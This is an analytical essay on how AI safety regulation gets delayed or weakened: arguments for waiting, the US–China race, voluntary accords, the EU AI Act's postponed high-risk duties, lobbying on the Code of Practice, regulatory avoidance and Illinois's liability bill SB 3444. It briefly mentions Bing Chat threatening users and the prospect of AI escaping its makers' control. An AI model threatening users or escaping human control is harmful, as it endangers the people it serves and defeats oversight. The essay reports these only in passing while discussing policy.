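Even Trump's denial had practical limits. Later in September he and Huang both joined the White House accord, which includes monitoring teams and auditors that would make little sense if the risk were a hoax. Since the accord is voluntary, they could join it and still oppose every binding rule. Wilcox's column, written after Anthropic sold shares to the public, and Freedom Bunker's December 1 article both focus mostly on the company's motives. The Freedom Bunker article even defends Sacks on the grounds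 that he never dismissed the underlying risks.

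## How can a developer accept the risk and still put off the rule?

The witness in the invented hearing who asked for five years has conceded that future models could be very dangerous. She must now show that a later rule would be better than one passed today, by enough to outweigh any harm done in the meantime. People who ask for time usually say that the evidence is too thin, that regulation would stifle innovation, that a rival country would take the lead, or that companies are already doing what the rule would require. These reasons often appear in the same letter, but each needs its own evidence.

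### More evidence first

A rule based on a misunderstanding of the danger can waste money or make things worse, and legislatures are slow to fix their mistakes. So it makes sense to wait if better evidence will arrive before the harm does. Waiting gains nothing if nobody is collecting that evidence, and it is very harmful if the first convincing evidence is a catastrophe.

Newsom gave a version of this argument when he vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, writing that policy must rest on "empirical evidence and science". Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress had told him there was little scientific evidence that advanced models would cause mass casualties. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, wanted to keep the existing rules until researchers understand AI's *marginal risk*, the risk it adds beyond that of ordinary computer systems. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based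 AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) collects these statements and argues that demanding so much proof in advance keeps governments from ever getting it.

One problem is that companies hold much of the evidence. In February 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat assistant produced threats against some users, and Microsoft fixed the fault but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Companies also have a reason not to write about faults, since lawyers commonly warn that a jury may see an engineer's email about a possible defect. A clean record can also mislead. The space shuttle *Challenger* launched successfully nine times before it was destroyed on its tenth launch.

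Casper and colleagues distinguish *substantive* rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from *process* rules, which govern how they go about it. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a required nutrition label is a process rule. They accept that thin evidence can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they think it is a reason to hurry with a process rule, because registering models, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers all produce the missing evidence. They list 15 such measures. In February 2025 they found only one, a government AI institute, fully in place in the United States, though the three state laws have since added several for the developers they cover.

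This answers most objections to incident reporting but helps less with audits. The 15 measures include independent risk assessments, but the witness said auditors lack an accepted method, and requiring assessments does not supply one. SB 1047 also went beyond process rules by making developers liable for severe harm, so a person could agree with Casper and colleagues and still think Newsom was right to veto it.

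Casper and colleagues also think the demand for more evidence has an ugly history. In disputes over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change, industries promoted slanted research and told the press that nobody knew enough to act. Casper and colleagues print three quotations without names: one from a cancer doctor who testified to Congress about tobacco in 1965, one from Fred Singer's 1990 paper against climate action, and one from Lofgren's letter. The three are hard to tell apart. But a careful scientist with weak evidence would use much the same words. The tobacco companies were dishonest because they already had the evidence they claimed to be waiting for.

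*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Newsom requested in the month of his veto, describes how tobacco companies responded to evidence that smoking caused lung cancer. By the 1950s that evidence was strong and the companies' own research confirmed it, but in 1954 they paid for public statements that stressed the uncertainty. The first federal rule, in 1966, required a one-line warning on cigarette packs, which the companies had lobbied for in place of something stronger. In 1998 the four largest companies settled with 52 state and territorial attorneys general, at an estimated cost of $200 billion to $240 billion over the first 25 years.

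Casper and colleagues use the tobacco example to cast suspicion on people who ask for evidence. Bommasani and colleagues use it to argue that when only the manufacturer knows how dangerous a product is, the government should make the manufacturer disclose what it knows and have somebody independent check. They say they do not attribute the tobacco industry's motives to AI companies, many of which have called for transparency and published safety frameworks. Their argument holds even if every AI executive is honest, so a legislator can use it without proving bad faith.

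They also accept more kinds of evidence than Lofgren did in her letter, including simulations, adversarial tests and comparisons with earlier technologies. They point out that nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do extensive harm. The example favors their case somewhat, because physicists had a well-tested theory behind that prediction and nobody has a comparable theory of advanced AI.

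The most pointed charge in *Pitfalls* concerns a 2024 article, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, in which 17 researchers asked for a "high evidentiary standard" before governments adopt "highly committal" policies. The article did not disclose that five of them had ties to for-profit companies. One was Meta's vice president of AI research, and the others had co-founded companies such as World Labs, Together.ai and Databricks. In October 2024 the article gained a note saying that several authors had unlisted affiliations, but it still did not name them. Casper and colleagues are right to complain, because readers needed that information.

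These researchers' ties to AI companies are a poor guide to what they want, though. Fei-Fei Li, a co-founder of World Labs, later led the California Report with two others. Percy Liang of Together.ai was a senior adviser to it, and Rishi Bommasani was a lead writer of both documents. The California Report recommends that governments require AI companies to publish information about their systems. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that its contributors wanted to delay regulation to benefit their companies.

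In California, a law eventually followed the request for evidence. Newsom asked for a report in September 2024, received it in June 2025 and signed SB 53 that September. The new law left out the yearly audits and the liability for severe harm in SB 1047, so opponents got a rule that was both later and weaker.

### The cost to innovation

Every safety rule takes some of engineers' time away from building products. That justifies a delay only if the lost innovation is worth more than the harm the rule would prevent, and if waiting would make the rule better or less burdensome. Many people who argue for delay show only that a rule would slow development. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Vice President Vance warned that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off" (quoted in Abiri, 2025, *Mutually Assured Deregulation*). Nobody favours excessive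 regulation, so the disagreement is about which rules are excessive.

Some opponents do estimate what regulation would cost. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, claimed that the EU AI Act would cost Europe's economy €31 billion over five years and cut AI investment by almost 20 per cent. SOMO's *Innovation or irrelevance* cites the estimate as an example of economic scaremongering. SOMO, a Dutch non-profit that campaigns against the influence of large companies, points out that the Center belongs to the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), which takes money from Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft. ITIF called this sort of criticism "reductive, intellectually insulting nonsense" and said it would have reached the same conclusions without the funding.

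ITIF has a point, since SOMO does not show that the estimate is wrong. But if it is right, €31 billion over five years is only about 0.03 per cent of the EU's output, which is roughly €18 trillion a year. That would be a small cost if the Act prevented even one serious disaster. A one-fifth fall in investment would be a much bigger loss, so that figure deserves more scrutiny than the €31 billion.

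Abiri thinks regulation often helps innovation, because companies invest more readily when they know what the law requires of them. He relies mostly on research about environmental rules. Michael Porter and Claas van der Linde argued in 1995 that well-designed rules can push companies into improvements that offset the cost of complying, and a later review by Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato found that environmental rules generally had small effects on competitiveness. Abiri goes too far when he writes that environmental standards created Tesla and BYD, which also had generous subsidies. It is also unclear how well the research applies to AI, because a car maker can measure exhaust fumes and design an engine to reduce them, while an AI developer has no agreed measure of how likely its model is to cause a catastrophe.

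Casper and colleagues reply that their 15 measures should be cheap to comply with, because the biggest developers have already promised to do much of what the measures require, including risk assessments. A company that says it already does everything a rule requires can't easily claim that the rule would be ruinous. It can still claim that the expense comes from proving compliance to officials, which is often true for small companies. Bommasani and colleagues therefore warn against burdens that favour established companies, but they also cite seat belts, building codes and pesticide rules as cases in which regulation and innovation coexisted.

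So the argument, like Sacks's objection to a "DMV for AI", is much stronger against requiring approval before release than against requiring a few very large companies to report incidents.

### The race with China

In 2025 Senator Ted Cruz said the way to beat China was "to outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". In March of that year, OpenAI warned the White House that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030". People who argue this way may take the dangers of AI very seriously. They think the worst danger is that an authoritarian government will have the most powerful systems, so they want to win first and regulate afterwards.

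Abiri calls this bargain the "Regulation Sacrifice" and thinks it rests on three false premises: that a burst of speed produces a lasting lead, that regulation slows developers down enough to matter, and that the security gained by being first exceeds the danger of moving fast with few safeguards.

Abiri's evidence on the first premise comes mainly from Stanford's *AI Index*. On Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare the answers of rival models, the best American model led the best Chinese one by 9.3 per cent in January 2024 and by 1.7 per cent in February 2025. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 in about a year. The gaps narrowed even though the United States had around ten times as much AI computing power as China and attracted $109 billion in private AI investment in 2024, against China's $9.3 billion. Abiri attributes the convergence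 to falling costs, openly published models and researchers who change jobs. His example is DeepSeek, a Chinese company that reportedly trained a model comparable to one of OpenAI's for $6 million, although its total development costs were probably much higher.

These figures are weaker evidence than they seem. On a test like MMLU, the gap between two models has to shrink as both approach full marks, even if one is still far better at harder work. The figures also end in February 2025, which is a long time ago in this field.

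A defender of the race argument could say that a short lead is a reason to avoid delay. If a country leads by only three months, a three-month licensing process uses up the whole lead. Even a short lead could matter, because the first government with a system that could break into its rival's power grid, or do most of the research for the system's successor, might gain an advantage in those months that the rival could never make up. The rival also may not impose a similar delay. In 2023 China dropped a plan to license generative AI services in advance, although it kept security assessments and strict rules on content. The law professor Angela Huyue Zhang argues that this leniency may give Chinese companies a short-term advantage over American and European ones.

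Abiri concedes that the sacrifice might be rational if a year of superiority brought decisive benefits, but argues that it wouldn't. He thinks deregulation would help hostile governments spread disinformation, give more people the means to make biological weapons, and lead countries to deploy systems they can't control. If advanced AI is likely to escape its makers' control, there is no benefit in reaching it first. Someone who thinks control is fairly easy and Chinese dominance is the main danger will weigh the risks and benefits differently, and data on benchmark gaps won't settle that disagreement.

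Some rules also delay developers much more than others. Writing an incident report does not stop anyone from training a model, so the race argument can be sound against licensing but barely apply to most of what California, New York and Illinois require. Some safety requirements protect a lead. An intruder obtained details of OpenAI's technology in 2023, and a country gains little by racing ahead if its rival can steal the result, so requiring developers to secure their most capable models serves both safety and the lead. Slowing the leader may also slow the followers somewhat, since copying an advance is easier than making one and they would have less to copy.

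The race argument applies to rules that one country adopts alone, so an agreement between the rivals would remove the problem. But Abiri describes the American and Chinese governments both using the race to avoid such an agreement. American officials say that authoritarian states would ignore strict limits, and Beijing objects to any framework that might restrain its progress. Each government cites the other's freedom from limits as a reason not to accept any itself.

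### When a promise takes the place of a rule

The remaining argument for delay is that the rule is unnecessary because companies already do what it would require. This is sound if they do, if they will continue when it becomes expensive, and if the companies that have promised nothing pose little danger. Voluntary measures also have the advantage of speed, since a company can replace an outdated safety test within weeks, while a legislature may take years.

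Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, explain how such measures can also keep regulation away. They borrow the legal scholar Tim Wu's 2003 distinction between avoiding a law, as file-sharing networks help people do, and trying to change it, mainly by lobbying. Yew and Judge argue that safety and privacy techniques can be used for either purpose.

Their examples of avoidance include federated learning, which trains a model on data that stays on users' devices. Commenting on the draft EU AI Act in 2021, Google asked for privacy techniques like this one to be given priority. It added that developers who used them would have trouble proving that their data met the draft's requirements or giving officials access to it. Keeping data on people's phones may well protect their privacy, but it would also have kept inspectors from examining it.

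A developer can accept the risk and still argue that the science of testing for it is too young to support detailed rules. In their safety frameworks, the leading developers promise to add particular protections if tests show that a model has reached a particular level of capability. They describe the tests as rigorous, and OpenAI calls its own "science-backed". But when California considered SB 1047, Amodei wrote that the "nascency" of this science was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early", and OpenAI had made a similar point to the US government in 2023. Yew and Judge describe the result as a loop, in which governments and universities are called on to help the young science mature, often with money from the companies. This outside involvement makes the voluntary frameworks more respectable, and binding rules then seem less urgent.

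Amodei's position is more consistent than this account suggests, because a test can be good enough for a company to act on and still change too often to write into a statute. But a legislature can address that in how it drafts the law, by requiring every large developer to publish a safety framework and letting each company choose its tests, as California did with SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed. Yew and Judge don't claim that these techniques fail to protect people. They also don't identify a safety bill that legislators abandoned because a company had a framework, so their work shows how a framework could replace a law more than it shows that one has.

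Anthropic had pledged in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if it did not have adequate safeguards, but it dropped the pledge when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is the race argument applied to companies. A developer that stops while its rivals carry on gives up its position and may prevent very little. Amodei had said something similar about countries in 2023, when he told Congress that an American pause would hand power to adversaries.

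That is a reasonable worry for one company. But a pledge that lapses when a competitor is close doesn't protect the public in a close race, when developers are most tempted to cut corners. A law binding all developers would ease the worry, at least among companies in the same country. SB 53 was already in force in February and did not prevent the change, because it requires a framework but leaves most of its contents to the developer.

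The White House accord of September 2026 has more signatories but no more legal force, although President Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026).

In March 2025, OpenAI had proposed a similar arrangement, which Abiri quotes as a "voluntary partnership between the federal government and the private sector", and had complained that a patchwork of state rules could slow innovation and weaken American leadership. Huang, another signatory, wants officials to use existing laws before they write new ones. An accord suits both positions because it provides for some monitoring without a new statute. It could still lead to a statute if auditors use the time to develop methods that a legislature can later require, but it will replace a mandatory audit bill if members of Congress cite it as a reason to drop the bill.

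### Europe postpones its high-risk duties

In the European Union, a request for delay became law. The AI Act puts duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets a loan. Most of those duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026.

Pressure to loosen the EU's AI Act began almost as soon as it entered into force in August 2024. The following month Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, cited it as an example of over-regulation in a report on competitiveness for the European Commission. In the first half of 2025, according to SOMO, the largest technology companies averaged more than one meeting with senior Commission staff per working day, and AI was the most common topic. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including ASML and Mistral, published an open letter asking the Commission to pause the Act's rollout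 for two years. The American government also raised concerns about the EU's rules, according to TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027*.

The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, in a package of changes to digital laws called the Digital Omnibus. Its executive vice president, Henna Virkkunen, said this was "not about backing down from the rules". She wanted the technical standards and guidelines to be ready before companies had to comply. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the recitals of the final law, which set out its reasons, also mention that member states were late setting up enforcement authorities.

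The missing standards were a real difficulty. A company may comply with the Act without them, but following an official standard gives it a legal presumption that it has complied, and without one it has to guess what a regulator will accept. The lawyer Joerg Heidrich, quoted in The Decoder's *Europe's answer to AI regulation complexity is to just delay most of it*, considered the original date practically impossible to meet and the delay inevitable. (Industry helps to write the standards, so their lateness is not wholly outside its control, although that doesn't mean companies slowed them on purpose.)

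Negotiators for the member states and the European Parliament reached a deal in May 2026, and the Omnibus entered into force on July 27, six days before the high-risk duties would have begun.

| Part of the AI Act | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on practices such as social scoring | February 2, 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2, 2025 | Unchanged |
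| Commission's power to fine the makers of those models | August 2, 2026 | Unchanged |
| Telling people they are dealing with AI, and disclosing deepfakes | August 2, 2026 | Unchanged |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2026, for systems already on the market |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, as in hiring or credit | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
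| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices and lifts | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

The delay mainly helped banks, employers and the companies that sell them specialised software. It did not apply to the duties that matter most to frontier developers.

Legislators also rejected some of the Commission's proposals. Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that they kept a softer version of companies' duty to make sure their staff understand AI, which the Commission had wanted to drop. According to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes back start date for high-risk AI rules in surprise deal*, they also restored a requirement that providers register systems they consider exempt from the high-risk rules, and added bans on AI that generates child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. They set fixed dates as well, so the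 high-risk duties will begin in December 2027 even if the standards are unfinished, unless legislators pass another law to postpone them again.

For some systems, however, the delay may be permanent. A high-risk system that is on the market before the new date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards, though different rules apply to systems meant for public authorities. Software that a company starts selling to employers in 2027 could therefore remain outside the high-risk rules unless its design changes significantly. Under the old timetable, those rules would have covered it from the start.

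Some critics of the Act dislike the delay for the opposite reason. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the Omnibus gave Brussels more time but made mostly cosmetic changes. If so, companies will face much the same excessive duties in December 2027.

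## How are safety rules made hard to apply or easy to escape?

The EU postponed its duties for high-risk AI systems openly, by amending the law. A safety requirement can also become much weaker without any change to its text. Companies may help write the details that officials later apply, or arrange their products so that the rule doesn't cover them. This is entrenchment, and it is often hard to recognise because the same conduct can have ordinary reasons. Regulators need advice from people who build models, and a company may leave a country simply because complying would cost more than it earns there.

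### Who writes the details

The AI Act tells the makers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", but it doesn't specify which tests to run or how thorough the tests should be. Legislators left those details to a Code of Practice. The Code is voluntary, and Crowell & Moring's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Published* (2025) warns that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. But it is the most detailed description of what compliance might look like, so weak provisions in the Code also weaken the Act.

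Industry can gain influence over such a document without anyone planning it. Legislators postpone the technical questions because they can't answer them. The drafters then need information that only developers have, so they meet developers more often than anyone else. The document is also voluntary, so the drafters need developers to sign it and have a reason to remove whatever developers most dislike.

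The Commission appointed 13 experts, who started work in September 2024 and took comments from about 1,000 participants, according to Euronews (2025). The fullest account of the lobbying is *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation that Corporate Europe Observatory published with the German group LobbyControl in April 2025. Both groups campaign against corporate influence, and some of their interviewees were anonymous, but they obtained confidential papers that Google and Microsoft had sent to member states. The German parliament's lobby register contains another lobbying paper on the same draft, the unsigned *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*.

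These papers concern the second draft, from December 2024. The third appeared on March 11, 2025.

| Provision | Second draft | Third draft | Who had asked for a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale illegal discrimination | A systemic risk that developers must assess | One of the "other types of risk for potential consideration" | Google and Microsoft, in identical wording |
| Copyright in datasets obtained from others | "Copyright due diligence" | "Reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information" | Google and Microsoft objected to the duty; the unsigned paper asked for "reasonable efforts" |
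| Use of a model to infringe copyright | Prohibited | "Reasonable efforts" to reduce the risk of infringing output | Technology companies, according to Corporate Europe Observatory |
| Risk assessment by outsiders | Mandatory | Still included | The unsigned paper opposed making it mandatory |

The companies did not get everything they wanted. Slaughter and May's *AI Act's new GPAI Code out finally* reports that industry bodies were still complaining about "burdensome" external risk assessments after the third draft.

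Corporate Europe Observatory thinks the identical wording proves that Google and Microsoft coordinated their positions. The companies may just have copied the same trade association's text, which would be a routine kind of coordination. Neither possibility explains why the drafters agreed.

The companies' argument that the Code went beyond the Act is unconvincing on discrimination. *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), by the digital rights group CDT, points out that the Act's definition of systemic risk includes harm to fundamental rights and that its recitals mention discrimination by name. The unsigned paper argues more convincingly that the Code should stick to risks that developers can reduce in the model itself. Whether a hiring tool discriminates depends partly on how an employer sets it up, and the Act's high-risk duties are meant to deal with that. But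 those duties don't apply yet, so for now neither set of rules requires much.

The drafters may also have been responding to politics. EPRS (2025), the European Parliament's research service, notes that the new Commission's aim of cutting red tape put the Code in a difficult position. In February 2025, a week after Meta and Google had criticised the Code, Commissioner Henna Virkkunen promised that it would not create "any extra burden". The softer draft came out the next month. The effect of the lobbying is hard to separate from that of the Commission's own policy, because the companies were lobbying the Commission too.

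Model developers had better access to the drafters than their critics did. The drafters held special workshops for companies that make models and reportedly invited 15 American companies. Around 350 other organisations could not attend. They had to submit questions in advance through an online tool and could react to other speakers only with emojis. They got one workshop of their own, after the third draft, when organisers told them that only minor changes were still possible. Google, however, complained to the Commission that developers were "heavily outweighed by other stakeholders". Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain said the arrangement could be seen as a compromise, since the Act did not oblige the Commission to include civil society at all.

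The final Code came out in July 2025. IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice* reports that Brando Benifei, who had led the Parliament's work on the Act, said legislators had secured important provisions on fundamental rights and copyright, and that developers had "obtained important concessions". CCIA Europe, a branch of the trade association that fought Connecticut's law, still called the burden "disproportionate" in *AI Act* (2025).

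Companies influenced the Code a good deal but didn't control it. The Act called for a code, and the Commission had an obvious reason to consult the people who build the models. Corporate Europe Observatory argues that lobbying in 2023 had already replaced binding duties with voluntary ones. If that is right, the companies helped create this arrangement. In their papers on the Code, they ask for lighter rules but don't ask the Commission to abandon it.

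### Staying outside the law

A company that can't change a rule may be able to arrange its business so that the rule doesn't apply. Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, call this *avoision*, a blend of "avoidance" and "evasion". They use the word for conduct that obeys the letter of a law, defeats its purpose and saves the company money. They cite estimates that complying with the AI Act can cost up to €400,000 for some systems, while the highest fines are €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide revenue. Companies therefore have good reason to obey every duty that applies to them, but also to keep the number of those duties as low as possible.

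Their taxonomy has three tiers, which differ in how much of the Act the company escapes:

- In the scope tier, a company tries to avoid the Act entirely. It might have a person approve each of the system's outputs, then argue that the system isn't autonomous enough to count as AI. People tend to accept a machine's advice, so the reviewer may not make it much safer.
- In the exemptions tier, a company claims one of the Act's exceptions, such as those for scientific research and open-source software, without providing the benefit that justified the exception. For example, it could publish a model that is too expensive for anyone else to run.
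- In the categories tier, a company accepts that the Act applies but aims for a class with lighter duties. The Act treats a general-purpose model as a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, so a developer might use a very large model to produce a smaller one that stays below the limit and performs almost as well.

A company could avoid the EU AI Act's stricter duties by changing the category its product falls under. Suppose it has built software that marks exams. The Act lists education as a high-risk area, so if the company sells the software for that purpose, it will have to meet the high-risk duties once they apply. It could instead release the same software as a general-purpose model and mention education as one of many uses. The duties for general-purpose models are lighter, even for models that pose a systemic risk. Schools would still use the software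 to mark exams, and it would make the same mistakes.

The school might then also be worse off legally. Under the Act, a customer who changes a system's intended purpose can take over the duties of the company that made it. If the company never mentioned marking, a school that used the model for marking could become responsible for software it cannot test.

Bad faith would be difficult to prove, because most general-purpose models really are useful for many things, including schoolwork. Yew and her co-authors think companies may already be describing their models as general to escape the high-risk duties. They cite Anthropic's work in education but offer no evidence that Anthropic had this motive. They acknowledge that most of their examples are hypothetical, since the Act is new and no court has interpreted it.

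There is a documented case under another law, Illinois' law on biometric data such as face scans. When people sued Google under it, Google argued that the law did not apply because the relevant conduct had taken place on remote servers. The court refused to dismiss the case, noting that Illinois residents had taken the photographs and uploaded them from an Illinois internet address. Google presumably chose its server locations for ordinary reasons, not to escape Illinois law, and its lawyers later used those locations in its defence.

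Legislators sometimes want developers to stay below a limit. If a smaller model is less dangerous, a developer that trains one to avoid the systemic-risk duties has made the public safer. Avoiding the duties this way is a problem when the limit is based on the wrong measure, as it is if the smaller model is just as capable.

Yew and colleagues recommend closing the loopholes with independent risk assessments and more precise technical standards. Both would probably help, but companies also take part in writing standards. The industry softened the Code of Practice by lobbying and could try to keep the loopholes open the same way. Yew and colleagues deliberately leave that kind of lobbying out of their taxonomy.

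### Jobs, contracts and shares

Most people who know how advanced models work learned it at the companies that build them. A government that refused to hire them would have staff who couldn't check what developers told it. For example, Geoffrey Irving worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before he became chief scientist of Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests models for the government. In May 2026 he announced that he was leaving and starting a non-profit research organisation, according to Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?*.

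Moves between government and industry can weaken a rule in a few ways. Officials who hope for a job at a company may go easy on it. Former officials can sell a company their contacts and their knowledge of how ministries make decisions. Officials who come from industry may sincerely share its view of which rules are reasonable.

The best-known AI case is Cédric O, France's former secretary of state for digital affairs, who became an adviser to and shareholder in the French developer Mistral. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) lists him as an example of the "revolving door". He left the government in 2022 and Mistral was founded in 2023, so he can't have done the company favours as a minister. The worry is that his contacts may have helped Mistral while governments were negotiating the AI Act. His move alone doesn't show that he took the job to block rules,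 or that Mistral hired him for that purpose rather than for his general knowledge of government.

Birhane and colleagues searched 100 news articles for 27 mechanisms of this sort and counted 249 instances. They caution that the study does not measure how much capture occurs. The count depends on what journalists choose to cover, and a mechanism such as hiring a former official may not change any decision.

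Contractors can also have conflicts of interest. The Commission's AI Office hired the consultancies Wavestone and Intellera and the think tank CEPS to help run the drafting of the Code of Practice. Corporate Europe Observatory found that Microsoft had chosen Wavestone in 2023 to help French companies adopt its Copilot assistant, and had given it a partner award in late 2024, while Wavestone was working on the Code. Intellera belonged to Accenture, which described itself as a key partner of several developers. CEPS's corporate members, who pay €15,000 to €30,000 a year, included Google, Meta, Microsoft, Apple and Amazon's cloud business.

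None of the three wrote the Code. They organised meetings and gathered questions, and participants said the three also reviewed or summarised written comments for the drafters. This last task matters most because a person who summarises hundreds of comments can leave some out, though the investigation doesn't show that anyone did. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the two campaign groups that such ties "does not necessarily and automatically" amount to a conflict of interest, though they could be a political problem. Kroet (2025) reported in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* that the groups took the matter to the European Ombudsman. The Commission seems to have hired the consortium for ordinary reasons, since it used an existing agreement from 2022. Declaring the ties publicly would have let others judge whether they mattered.

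Owning shares creates a more direct conflict of interest, because the owner loses money if a rule makes the company less valuable. Transformer reports that, according to financial disclosures, President Trump bought between $1 million and $5 million of Nvidia stock a week before the Commerce Department approved sales of Nvidia chips to China. The Trump Organization said he had no role in the investments. The timing doesn't show that the shares affected the decision, although it looks bad. The decision also concerned exports rather than a safety requirement for developers.

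A whole government can also acquire a financial interest in a developer. OpenAI has proposed that the US government take a 5 per cent stake in the company, according to CSIS's *Illinois Mandates Third-Party Audits of Frontier Labs*. If a strict safety law then reduced OpenAI's value by $100 billion, the government would lose $5 billion on paper, so it would have a financial reason to go easy on OpenAI and to favour it over its rivals. There are respectable reasons for public ownership, such as giving taxpayers a share of the profits, and the proposal is not evidence that OpenAI wants to weaken its regulators.

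### Dependence and threats to leave

Only a few companies make the most capable models. When a government uses one of these models for important work, punishing its maker may interrupt that work, so officials may let a violation pass even if the company makes no threats.

In May 2026 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said his department was using Anthropic's Mythos model to find security flaws, though he did not expect to resolve its broader dispute with the company. This suggests a government will keep using a product it can't easily replace, even during a dispute with the supplier. The Pentagon came to rely on Mythos because it did this work well, and nothing suggests Anthropic offered it to avoid regulation. Despite this reliance, the Trump administration put export controls on Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable, and later lifted them.

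Some companies threaten to leave a market. In May 2023, while the EU was still negotiating the AI Act, Sam Altman said OpenAI would stop operating in Europe if it could not comply. A few days later he said OpenAI had no plans to leave. A threat like this puts pressure on officials because they would be blamed if their citizens and businesses lost the product.

Developers could also threaten not to sign the voluntary Code of Practice. Meta's chief lobbyist said that the company would not sign without significant changes, and Google also cast doubt on its participation. This was a milder threat than withdrawing a product, because a company that refuses to sign is still bound by the Act. But it was effective, because the Code is nearly worthless if the largest developers ignore it. One participant from civil society told Corporate Europe Observatory that the Code would be "a joke" without the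 companies' signatures, so the drafters wanted to give them just enough to get them to sign.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral said they would sign the final version of the Code. Meta refused, saying that "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI", according to Mishcon de Reya's *The General Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice*. Meta had used the possibility that it wouldn't sign to demand changes, so it clearly meant to weaken the Code. It still refused after the drafters made concessions, which suggests that it meant what it said.

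A company can have good commercial reasons to leave Europe. The estimated €400,000 cost of compliance is trivial for a frontier developer but could exceed a small company's European profit. Large companies may worry more about fines. If a company earns 4 per cent of its worldwide revenue in Europe, a fine of 7 per cent of worldwide revenue would equal nearly two years of its European revenue. A vague rule makes that risk harder to judge, so a company might reasonably hold back a product until officials explain what the rule means. When a company threatens to leave, officials should ask which provision causes the difficulty and how much compliance would cost, since a company with a real problem ought to be able to tell them.

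### Limits on liability

A law that limits a developer's liability gives the developer less reason to prevent harm. Extra precautions no longer save it money, insurers have less reason to check on it, and victims can't use a lawsuit to obtain its internal records.

In February 2026 Illinois state senator Bill Cunningham introduced SB 3444. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026) would have protected developers from liability for "critical harms", which it defined as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage, caused or materially enabled by a frontier model. The definition covered only cases where someone made or used a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or where the model acted with no meaningful human intervention and did something that would be a crime if a person did it.

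To get this protection, a developer had to meet three conditions:

- It had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly.
- It had published a safety protocol and followed it before releasing the model.
- It had published a transparency report when it released the model, with a summary of its risk assessments.

A developer was exempt from the two publishing conditions if it could not reasonably foresee that the new model would differ materially from one it had already evaluated. A developer with a similar protocol could also qualify by letting a federal agency test its models, or by agreeing to the safety requirements adopted under Article 56 of the EU AI Act, which provides for the Code of Practice. A company that had helped to soften the Code could therefore have gained protection in Illinois by agreeing to it.

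The biggest gap was that the bill shielded careless developers from lawsuits over catastrophic harm, provided they had followed their own protocol and published their report. Suppose a developer negligently failed to notice that its model could help people make a nerve agent. If an attacker then killed 50 people with the model's help, their families could sue the developer under ordinary law, but if he killed 200, the bill would have stopped the families from suing.

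In *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026), Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, said that courts usually disregard a company's state of mind when its activity is highly dangerous, and that intent would be very hard to prove in a case about AI. Gabriel Weil of Touro University told Munis that the bill's approach was "pretty indefensible". Munis also writes that the bill had no way to enforce the safety plan. That is a little too harsh, because a developer that ignored its plan before release would have lost its protection.

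Governments sometimes limit liability for good reasons. The United States caps what nuclear operators must pay for an accident because investors might not otherwise fund reactors, but it also makes operators buy insurance and contribute to a shared fund for victims. SB 3444 required neither, so the victims of a careless developer would have had to look elsewhere for compensation.

OpenAI testified in support of the bill, and a spokesperson said the approach would reduce serious risks while letting people and businesses use the technology. Anthropic opposed it as a "get-out-of-jail-free card" and backed a rival bill, SB 3261, which would have required published safety plans and incident reports. In 2024, Anthropic had asked California legislators to drop enforcement that would apply before any harm had occurred. The two positions are consistent, because a company that wants enforcement only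 after a disaster can't easily support removing liability for disasters too.

OpenAI changed its position in May, when Caitlin Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate in writing that "we do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444". She explained that OpenAI had backed the bill because it would help align state rules with emerging national standards. Some people had mistaken the company's silence about the safe harbour for approval.

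That explanation is hard to accept because SB 3444 made publishing a safety protocol and a transparency report conditions of the protection, not requirements for every developer. Without the protection, the bill would have had almost nothing left to support. According to Transformer, the bill's sponsor had also called it "an initiative of OpenAI". That is good evidence that the company sought the bill, but not that it wrote the clause on liability.

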